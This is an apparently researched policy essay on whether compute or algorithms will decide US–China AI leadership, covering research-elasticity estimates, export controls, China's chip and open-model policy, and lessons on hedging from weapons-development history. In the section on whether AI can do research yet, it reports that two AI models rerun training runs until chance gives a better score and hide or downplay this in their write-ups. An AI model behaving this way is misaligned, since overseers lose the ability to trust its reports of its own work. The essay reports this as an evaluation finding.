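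But frontier models also grew enormously, and experiments that once helped a lab learn about its best model may now be too small to do so. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments near frontier size. Each such experiment had become more expensive, even though chips had become cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10, a value their model does not allow but one that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

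The disagreement is about what counts as an experiment. In the debate over *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, one side points out that compute for AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet in 2012 without either input becoming a hard limit. The other side answers that the number of near-frontier experiments has not grown since then, so the history doesn't show whether a shortage of them would slow research. The MIT finding that some improvements show their value only at large scale gives the second position some support, as do the interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, where most of the AI researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run.

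The data cannot settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and no direct record of research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they accept that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI suggest that final training runs took less than a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024. The wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

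Other modellers have had to choose a value. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses 1 for its main results, while the GATE model uses 0.61. Tadepalli borrowed GATE's figure, with a range from 0 to 0.83, to study whether AI research could keep accelerating without additional chips or human staff. For that to happen in the model, AI systems must quickly take over new research tasks and quickly become cheaper to run. The first condition looks likely to hold. The second is a close call, because each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and progress could slow if that figure were below 2. Research accelerated by itself in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but this is not a forecast of how likely that is, because the simulations draw on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

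Learning the elasticity exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result, although Whitfill and Wu consider the elasticity crucial. This is because Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments. Its elasticity describes how far automated tasks can make up for tasks that still need humans, so the 2% figure is not evidence that a lab can do without experiments.

### What a lab gains from 3.5 times the compute

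Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, models how much a compute lead speeds up research. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research roughly 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The gain is smaller than 3.5-fold because teams working at the same time repeat some of each other's work, and some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

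A common way to express this is:

research speed ratio = (compute ratio)^λ

If λ is 1, research can be parallelized perfectly. Parrack's numbers imply a λ of about 0.5, so the speed advantage is roughly the square root of the compute advantage. With a λ of 0.3, the same lab would be only 1.5 times as fast, and with 0.8 it would be 2.7 times as fast.

Even a 1.9-fold advantage, if it lasted a year, would widen a seven-month lag to about 18 months, assuming that progress is proportional to research speed and that the follower cannot copy the leader. The lag here is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's current position. It would grow more slowly if ideas became harder to find, because the leader would reach the hard ones first.

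Parrack, who was arguing that American labs could afford to slow down, considers three ways in which the compute advantage might fail:

- *China pools its chips and the United States does not.* Four Chinese labs of equal size would together have 14% more compute than the American lab, and with a λ of 0.5 their research would be about 7% faster.
- *Export controls fail.* If the Chinese lab's compute doubled, the American lab's advantage in speed would fall from 1.9-fold to 1.3-fold.
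- *China overtakes the United States in capability.* The 1.9-fold figure assumes equally good models, and a better model would get more research out of each chip.

Copying may be a bigger problem than any of these. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it by distilling models or stealing weights and methods. Copying may already have cancelled much of the advantage American labs gained from extra compute, which would help explain why the Chinese lag has stayed so short. Another possible explanation is that extra compute did little to speed up research while humans did most of it. Automating research could make extra compute more useful without making copying any harder.

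### Limits to working in parallel

A fixed λ also implies that more compute always makes research faster, however much a lab already has. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible because a research project can use only so many researchers productively at any given time. For example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test several rounds of improvements.

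Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, proposes that the outcome depends on how fast this limit rises. If the tools for dividing and coordinating work improve at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the limit never constrains progress. If they improve more slowly, progress may still accelerate but take longer to do so. If they improve even more slowly, automation could raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

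AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know. But they are also more alike, which could slow research. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

A low limit would help a country with fewer chips. Once it had enough compute to run all the AI researchers a project could use, a rival with more chips could not do that project much faster, though it could use the extra chips for other projects. Long sequences of dependent calculations would also favour the country with the fastest chips, which may not be the one with the most. But Trammell acknowledges that hardly anyone has studied how quickly the limit moves.

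### Whether AI can do the research yet

All of this assumes that a copy of a model can do useful research. Owen and Bye (2026) tested this for Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on a data-centre chip and asked them to invent a better way of training a model after pre-training. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI model had seen that method or could use the internet.

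Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and after adjusting for that Owen and Bye credited it with 15%. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and they hid this or played it down in their write-ups. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still fell short of its gain, so the models had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

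This was a single task, but a different kind of test had a similar result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which AI agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents completed the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected the agents' research.

Running more copies of current models may not help much if they can find only the easier improvements. *Does AI speed up research?* estimates that in March 2026 an agent could find improvements to a leading algorithm worth about a week of a professional's work. Running the agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth, because it had already found the easier improvements and could not find harder ones. The research value of extra chips would then depend on whether a better model became available to use them.

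AI can nevertheless speed up research that humans direct. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on well-defined tasks since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

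METR's estimate is the best direct evidence that AI is already speeding up frontier research, though Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The estimate is compatible with Owen and Bye's result, because a model that cannot invent a training method can still write the code, build the datasets and run the tests for people who can. If so, research still depends on human researchers, and a country cannot yet replace them by buying chips.

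### More workers from the same model

Compute could decide leadership without making research faster. In a 2025 RAND commentary, Lennart Heim compared AI chips to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still make an excellent product, but it cannot make as many units. Similarly, China can concentrate enough compute to train a competitive model and still not have enough to run it widely. Heim argued that with ten times the compute, the United States could field ten times as many AI workers in fields from drug discovery to logistics, even if both countries' models were equally good.

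Parrack makes the same argument with a ninefold national lead and adds that the advantage could grow. If China had one unit of compute and put half of it into research, it would have half a unit left for other uses. The United States, with nine units, could match that research effort and have 8.5 units left, 17 times as much. This assumes that only one American lab matches the Chinese effort. If four competing labs each did so, the ratio would still be 14 to 1.

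More efficient inference could offset part of a lead in chips. If Chinese models did the same work with a third of the compute, a ninefold lead in chips would become a threefold lead in AI workers. To keep that advantage, Chinese labs would have to keep their methods secret, but they publish many of them. Tadepalli relies most on an estimate that the compute needed to run a model falls about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, cancelling a ninefold lead would take a head start of almost two years in efficiency.

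Whether cheap models are good enough depends on the work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares frontier developers with developers on a small fixed budget. The gap in how well their models predict text shrinks, but on some other measures the frontier's lead grows forever. A country with less compute could therefore keep up in routine office work, where extra quality soon stops mattering, but fall further behind in work where the better of two opponents wins.

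Another reply is that an economy needs more than chips to gain useful AI workers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. People have to assign such models their tasks and check the results. The elasticity table applies here too, with supervisors in place of experiments. At an elasticity of 0.61, ten times as many AI workers under the same number of supervisors would produce only about twice as much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why arguments about the AI race treat models as decisive and give little attention to manufacturing, energy, engineering talent and logistics. Heim's tenfold workforce is best read as an upper limit that an economy approaches as its firms and public bodies learn to use AI.

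### Which inputs anyone has measured

The models' equations are more precise than the numbers that go into them.

| Input | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| National compute ratio | 9 or 10 to 1 | Measured, to within about a factor of two |
| Compute spent on experiments | A third of training compute | Guessed from one company's reported ratio |
| Elasticity of substitution | From about 0 to 2.58 | Estimated from 27 observations, or borrowed from other models |
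| Gain from parallel research (λ) | About 0.5 | Assumed |
| Fall in the compute needed to run a model | 3.2-fold a year | Measured from prices, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Share of AI research that AI can do | Varies | Inferred from the length of tasks AI can complete |

The last input could become easier to observe. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but has published only the totals. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* is a public alternative that rates more than sixty research tasks from 0 to 5. Repeating the ratings every few months would show which tasks still need people. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that independent auditors verify how AI companies divide their compute, which would replace the guess about experiments with a figure.

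Trammell suggests measuring the gain from parallel research by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and observing when extra agents start to repeat each other's work. A government could afford this test, but the result might not hold for long. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* warns that experiments in the next year or two would use agents that cannot yet automate the whole research process, so they could show diminishing returns even if later models overcame that limit.

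### How a widening gap would look

If automated research were turning compute into a growing lead, Chinese models would fall further behind over several releases while the ratio of chips stayed about the same. Analysts would need to measure the gap in both capability and months, and include unreleased models, because a lab might use its best automated researchers only internally.

A longer Chinese lag could also come from the new American defences against distillation. Comparing American labs with each other avoids much of this problem, because they work under the same export rules and hire from the same pool of researchers. If the labs with the most research compute pulled steadily away from the others, and a lab's progress sped up when it moved chips from serving customers to running AI systems that do research, automated research would be the most likely explanation.

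METR's data may contain an early sign that Anthropic is pulling ahead of other developers. The acceleration is 1.9-fold for Anthropic's models alone but 1.4-fold when METR includes all developers. METR offers two other explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Repeating the calculation for each lab, on tests the developers have never seen, would help distinguish between the three explanations.

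## What the United States and China have bet on

Both governments have acted before better measurements were available. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's supply of advanced chips, while China has tried to build its own and its companies have released many of their models for free. Each policy rests on a forecast about which input will matter. Four years of results are weaker evidence of whose forecast was better than either side claims, partly because both governments kept changing their policies.

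### American controls since October 2022

The first controls, in October 2022, covered advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, dates the main expansions to October 2023 and December 2024. The rules limited chip performance, so Nvidia designed weaker chips to stay under the limits. DeepSeek trained V3 on one of these, the H800. When the 2023 rules covered the H800 too, Nvidia offered China the H20.

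In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country. Rhodium Group infers that one aim was to concentrate the training of large frontier models in the United States and trusted partner countries. The rule would also have protected some finished models by covering their trained parameters. Companies and allies protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

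The new administration also changed its mind about chip sales to China. In April 2025 it effectively banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), by ITIF, a think tank that opposed the ban, puts the cost to Nvidia at $5.5 billion. By the summer the administration was willing to allow the sales again, and former officials from Trump's first term called this a strategic misstep. According to Phenomenal World (2025), as recently as March no major technology company had dared to suggest that China should get leading American AI hardware.

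In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms in January in a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS would consider each license application individually instead of refusing by default. A seller could ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it had shipped to customers in the United States, and had to show that the exports would not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, which passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

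BIS still had a presumption against licensing chip exports to Chinese companies' own data centres abroad. But those companies could rent even better chips in other firms' data centres abroad, because the controls covered the sale of chips and not their remote use. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this loophole, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

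The administration then issued a regulation, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre they know will supply a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters in China. They also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

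Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, each with about the same score, so a Chinese company would need a licence to rent even half that many in one place. It might still rent smaller amounts without one at several separate sites, since the rule counts data centres together only if they are linked. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users.

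The November rule also formally cancelled the diffusion rule, including its control on model parameters, so American AI export policy is again almost entirely a bet on compute.

### China's chips, open models and draft controls

China was trying to make its own chips years before the American controls of 2022, through its Made in China 2025 programme and a national investment fund for chips. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan, adopted in October 2025, call for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. They support both compute and algorithms, calling for a more efficient supply of each, and of data. They also call for the full implementation of "AI+", a programme to spread AI through the economy.

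Beijing's handling of the H200 shows how much compute it will give up now to be independent later. The White House adviser David Sacks was saying in January that China was rejecting the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*), and the first shipments did not come until August. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several major Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips, but did not explain why.

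Many more may have reached Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two unnamed people who put the stockpile at about 600,000. If an H200 has a quarter to a third of the capacity of a B300, the stockpile equals 150,000 to 200,000 B300s, about the highest estimate of Huawei's entire output for 2026. The count is uncertain because, if the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost only $4,000, which is implausibly cheap. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the stockpile is smaller.

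Keeping American chips out of China guarantees Chinese chipmakers customers and gives Chinese programmers a reason to write software for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. But it also leaves Chinese AI companies with less compute while they are trying to catch up.

Chinese companies' open-weight models help Chinese AI spread abroad, but they also reveal methods, which Beijing now seems less willing to allow. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the overseas deployment of restricted models but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology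 could still be exported freely. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

The draft treats methods as strategic goods, much as the United States treats chips. It can't withdraw what DeepSeek and others have already published, so its effect will depend on how much Chinese labs invent from now on and whether they still want to publish it. Some labs were already becoming more secretive for commercial reasons.

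### The case that a compute lead is decisive

Anthropic and others who want tighter controls argue that talent, data and algorithms matter little without enough compute. They expect a lead in chips to produce a lead in methods, especially once models do much of the research themselves. Anthropic thinks people will probably look back on 2026 as America's chance to pull far ahead, because American labs have the best models and far more chips and money.

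On this view, China cannot soon replace the chips it is denied. Its factories lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei's total output will fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. Huawei's individual chips are also weaker. Feith estimates in *AI American Dream* that Nvidia's best are five to eight times as powerful, and that this could reach 17 times by 2027.

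Anthropic believes the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it blocked smuggling, overseas rental and distillation. China would then not match an American breakthrough model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies could use that time to set rules for the technology. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a further argument that, if automated AI research is dangerous enough that American labs should slow down, they can do so only if China does too.

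CSIS describes controls as half of the US strategy. The other half is domestic industrial policy and foreign partnerships that increase America's own compute. The compute gap can therefore widen even while China's supply grows.

### The case for keeping China dependent

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until 12 November 2026, argued that the United States would be in a stronger position without the controls. In his view, Chinese developers who build on American chips write software for them, adopt American standards and give Washington something to withhold later, while a ban sends those developers, and the revenue, to Huawei. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). BIS gave a similar reason for allowing H200 sales, saying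 they would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

ITIF also argues that designing each generation of chips costs so much that American companies need worldwide sales to pay for the next one. It says controls have already sped up Chinese self-reliance. In 2019 the Taiwanese company TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 chip. Huawei turned to Chinese factories after American restrictions cut it off from TSMC.

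Huang also doubted that controls could hold China back. In the interview with Patel, he said that AI calculations divide easily among many chips, so a country with abundant energy can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. He added that Anthropic had trained its Mythos model on a fairly ordinary amount of computing capacity, and that China already had that much. This is in tension with the argument from dependence, because a country with plenty of chips would lose little without American ones. Both claims can be true only if Chinese companies would choose American chips when available but Chinese AI would not slow much without them.

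Beijing's refusal to approve most H200 imports also weakens the case for selling. It suggests that Chinese officials agree with Huang that dependence gives the supplier power, and so refuse to become dependent. Huang's supporters can reply that Chinese officials learned this from Washington cutting off one chip after another. But the older chip programmes suggest that Beijing would have wanted independence anyway, though perhaps less urgently.

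The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports that critics of conditional sales also fear American companies could end up financing the Chinese capabilities meant to replace them.

Both camps have money at stake. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that controls restrain, while Nvidia lost billions from one ban and made billions from one licence. Business and enforcement can be closely connected. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, came under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. On 23 November the department placed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist.

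Much of the dispute is about timing. If AI takes over most AI research by 2028, today's lead in chips could matter enormously, and a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s would come too late. If progress is gradual, the United States might have a modest lead for a few years and then face a China that no longer needs American products. Anthropic and Huang could both be right about the effects of export controls and still disagree about whether to have them.

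### A record that both camps can claim

Chinese labs seem to be short of compute. Anthropic reports that leading ones name it as a chief constraint and blame export controls. An executive at a Chinese cloud company called the impact of supplying the restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic wants tighter controls and chose which statements to quote, so they are weak evidence by themselves. Companies' actions are stronger evidence. Chinese developers rent chips abroad despite the inconvenience, and American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. People rarely take such risks to supply buyers who already have plenty.

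Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average. In August 2026 Rhodium Group rated China's AI models equal to those of the G7 countries and their partners, but it rated the G7 side dominant in chips and cloud services.

Opponents of the controls argue that they have failed, since China remains close behind despite restricted access to the supposedly decisive input. When DeepSeek released R1, many of them said efficient methods had disproved the assumption that a frontier lab needs huge quantities of the newest chips. Supporters think the controls have worked despite leaks. They say China is behind because it lacks chips, and is close only because it smuggles chips, rents them abroad and distils American models. Either camp could also have explained a longer or shorter lag, so the lag alone is a poor test of their theories.

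Measuring what the controls achieved requires knowing how far behind China would have been without them, which nobody can observe. The controls added five months to the lag if it would otherwise have been two months, and nothing if it would have been seven anyway. They might even have shortened it, since Chinese labs with plenty of chips might have had less reason to economise and trailed by ten months. Epoch AI's record of the lag begins in 2023, after the first controls, and the industry had changed so much by then that even an earlier figure would not settle the question.

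There is also little evidence about how strict controls would work, because the United States has never had them for long. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until October 2023 and rent American chips overseas until November 2026. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* adds that enforcers cannot track AI chips well at scale, and that allies have often had looser rules. Supporters of strict controls can fairly say that nobody has tried their policy, though opponents can answer that any real policy of this kind will leak.

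Early press reports were a poor guide to how US sanctions would affect Huawei. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, collects reports that the first Trump administration's sanctions had left the company "crippled" or "decimated". China's hopes for AI chips now rest mainly on Huawei.

The November rule may provide a better test, because it should hurt some Chinese labs more than others. Companies that trained their models in Southeast Asia could lose much of their compute in 2027, while those that trained in China would lose little. If the first group then fell behind, that would be evidence that a lack of compute was slowing it. American defences against distillation would be less likely to explain the difference, because they affect both groups. The test would fail if the companies obtained licences, moved to smaller sites or bought more chips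 in China.

### Rhodium Group's two futures

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how two American policies would change the gap between all the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. The transactional policy would let Chinese companies rent American compute through the large American cloud companies. The strict policy would enforce the limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

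| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

The strict policy would double the gap from 6-fold to 12-fold in 2027. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, Chinese labs would need about eight extra months of progress to offset the doubling. At 10-fold a year, they would need fewer than four. Adding that time to the average lag of seven months gives a total of roughly 11 to 15 months, around the bottom of the range Anthropic hopes for. This estimate assumes that the lag responds fully to national compute, which may not have been true so far, and it leaves out any effect of reducing distillation.

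The size of the American lead in 2030 depends heavily on how many chips Chinese factories produce. Strict enforcement with fast growth in Chinese output leads to the same 5-fold gap as a transactional policy with slow growth. Huang's argument implies that these are the likely combinations, because strict enforcement pushes China to build its own chips and sales discourage it. Even if he were completely right, strict enforcement would leave the American lead no smaller in 2030 than sales would, and it would make the lead larger in 2027. But American companies would lose revenue in the meantime, and the United States would face a stronger Chinese chip industry after 2030, when the scenarios end.

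The case for strict export controls is much stronger if they have little effect on how fast Chinese chip output grows. They would then make the 2030 gap more than three times as wide if output grew slowly, and about 1.7 times as wide if it grew fast. The argument about self-reliance therefore depends on how much faster China builds chips because it cannot buy them, which nobody has measured.

Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, in which Washington fears Chinese retaliation too much to commit to either. Events in the week of the November rule were consistent with that. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that Beijing condemned the rule and promised countermeasures. Two days later, Trump and Xi met warmly in Shenzhen but left the disputes over AI chips unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen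 even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Both governments can affect the outcome they are betting on, because policy helps decide which input is scarce. Chips are scarce in China because Washington restricts their sale and, more recently, because Beijing restricts their import. Chinese methods have been widely available abroad because the labs published them, but the October draft could make them scarcer. With a 17-fold gap in compute, China would need methods 17 times as efficient as America's to match its effective compute, and the United States would very probably stay ahead. With a 3-fold gap, one good method that a Chinese lab kept secret might be enough for China to catch up.

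## How a state can hedge between compute and algorithms

A government that can't tell whether compute or algorithms will decide AI leadership can spend a little on several possibilities, learn which look promising, and commit most of its money later. In the 1950s, RAND economists studying how the US Air Force developed aircraft and missiles worked out when this approach makes sense.

### Buying information before committing

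Burton Klein and William Meckling argued in *Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions* (1958) that a developer should start with work that could lead to many products and narrow the choice as it learns. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) recounts their contrast between Mr. Optimizer, who looks for the best design at the outset, and Mr. Skeptic, who commits money in stages and reviews what he knows before each one.

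The Air Force's experience supported Mr. Skeptic's view. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, looked at 24 weapon projects begun since the Second World War and found that only three kept the engine their planners had first chosen. Three of six then-recent fighters ended up in quite different roles from those planned. Planners who optimised a design for one engine and one mission therefore often chose an engine or mission that later changed.

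Delay helps only if the developer can learn something cheaply in the meantime. If a $100 million project reveals nothing until the end, Klein advises backing the best estimate, because waiting brings no new information. But if spending $15 million or $20 million would remove much of the uncertainty, it is better to start several projects and drop the weak ones. Klein found that early learning was usually possible. A preliminary test of a jet engine cost perhaps $5 million to $15 million and predicted the engine's final performance much better than a paper study, though serious problems could still appear after the developer had spent $150 million.

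Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended parallel projects when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, re-examines Nelson's 1961 example, in which each fighter prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design is good and can be finished in another 20 months for $50 million, and a 60% chance that it is poor and needs another 50 months and $100 million.

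| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

The second prototype is worth more than it costs because it raises the chance of finding at least one good design from 40% to 64%. The third saves about four more months for $3 million, which is worthwhile if a month's delay costs $1 million. Scherer points out that Nelson ignored the cheapest plan, which is to test one design at a time and stop at the first good one. With these figures, that plan is better than testing two or three designs at once only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. A state that expects the AI race to be over in a few years therefore has more reason to pay for parallel efforts than one that expects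 it to last decades.

Hedging is more expensive in AI than in Nelson's example. A scale-dependent algorithm resembles Klein's $100 million project, because testing it properly takes a very large training run. So a state that follows Rosen's advice to delay production still has to own or rent a fair amount of compute.

### The Manhattan Project's routes to a bomb

In 1942 the American atomic bomb programme had five ways to produce the explosive material, and officials expected each to cost about $100 million. James Conant, one of the programme's leaders, wrote in May that all five looked equally promising, and that discarding some might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Their ranking changed several times. According to Scherer, centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but the programme cancelled the centrifuge plant less than a year later. Long after the war,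 centrifuges became poorer countries' preferred method.

The project went ahead with two large plants for enriching uranium and a site for making plutonium. It also explored several bomb designs. The favoured design was a gun that fired one piece of material into another, while a small group studied *implosion*, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core.

By the summer of 1944 the project had a workable uranium gun but not enough uranium for it, because the uranium plants were far behind schedule. The first plutonium from a reactor proved so unstable that it would have misfired in a gun, so the project had no workable plutonium bomb. Its leaders moved most of the Los Alamos laboratory's staff to implosion. They also brought in thermal diffusion, an enrichment method they had rejected earlier, and gave a contractor 90 days to build the plant. Thermal diffusion could enrich uranium only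 slightly, but it gave the two larger plants better starting material. By 1945 the three processes were working in sequence.

Lenfle argues that the Manhattan Project succeeded because its leaders could combine technical routes, add new ones and move people between them. He says earlier accounts wrongly assumed that managers only had to pick the best route. The enrichment plants were easy to combine because they all made the same product at different concentrations. A state can also combine compute and algorithms, so it rarely has to abandon either completely.

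The Manhattan Project spent very different amounts on keeping each route open. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein 2013) puts total spending by the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion. The thermal diffusion plant cost $16 million, and a back-up supply of heavy water for the reactors, which the project hardly used, cost $27 million. The two larger uranium plants together cost $990 million, and the plutonium site cost $390 million. The project had wartime urgency and almost unlimited money, and it is famous because it worked, so it shows how parallel efforts can save a programme but not how often they waste money.

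### Real options and robust plans

Economists call an investment a *real option* if it gives the investor the right, but not the obligation, to do something later. For example, a government can buy land and a grid connection for a data centre now and decide next year whether to fill it with chips. Real options include waiting, expanding, abandoning and switching, and Lenfle adds combining.

A good option also lets a state change its mind easily. When Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, stopped work on the gun-type plutonium bomb, he made sure the laboratory could resume it at any time in the next month with a delay of no more than a month. The measurements that ruled out the design were new and might have been wrong. A state that cuts a research programme could similarly keep the core team together for a while.

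*Robust decision-making* is a related method for people who do not trust their probabilities. Planners test each plan against many possible futures, find where it fails badly, and revise it, rather than looking for the best plan for the most likely future. They can compare plans by *regret*, the difference between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have achieved. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* offers European governments policies meant to work however AI develops, and warns them against acting decisively on a single scenario.

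### An example with invented payoffs

The numbers in this table are invented to show the reasoning and are not estimates. They are points on a scale of national benefit.

| Strategy | If compute decides | If algorithms decide | Average at even odds | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on compute | 90 | 40 | 65 | 40 |
| All on algorithms | 30 | 80 | 55 | 60 |
| Mixed | 75 | 70 | 72.5 | 15 |

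If *p* is the probability that compute decides, the expected payoffs are:

- all on compute: 40 + 50*p*
- all on algorithms: 80 − 50*p*
- mixed: 70 + 5*p*

The mix is best when the probability *p* is between about 0.18 and 0.67. A government can choose it without a precise forecast, as long as it has some confidence that *p* lies in that wide range.

The mix does this well because the example assumes diminishing returns, meaning that half the money buys more than half the benefit. If returns were proportional, an even split would earn 60 points in both futures, and its expected payoff would never exceed that of the better pure bet. But its largest regret would be 30, which is lower than that of either pure bet. So even with proportional returns, a government that mainly wants to avoid a terrible mistake has reason to hedge, though one that cares only about the average payoff does not.

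Hedging also makes forecasts less valuable. At even odds, a perfect forecast would raise the expected payoff from 72.5 to 85. A forecast that was right 80% of the time would raise it only to 75.5. One that was right 60% of the time would not raise it at all, because the government would keep the mix whatever the forecast was.

### When the mix is no longer best

The mix can perform much better or much worse under different assumptions. In each cell below, the first number applies if compute decides leadership and the second if algorithms do.

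| Assumption | All on compute | All on algorithms | Mixed | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90, 40 | 30, 80 | 75, 70 | Mixed if *p* is 0.18 to 0.67 |
| Compute and algorithms are complements | 60, 30 | 20, 60 | 75, 70 | Mixed at any *p* |
| Only the leader benefits, and leading takes 80 points | 100, 0 | 0, 100 | 0, 0 | The likelier pure bet |
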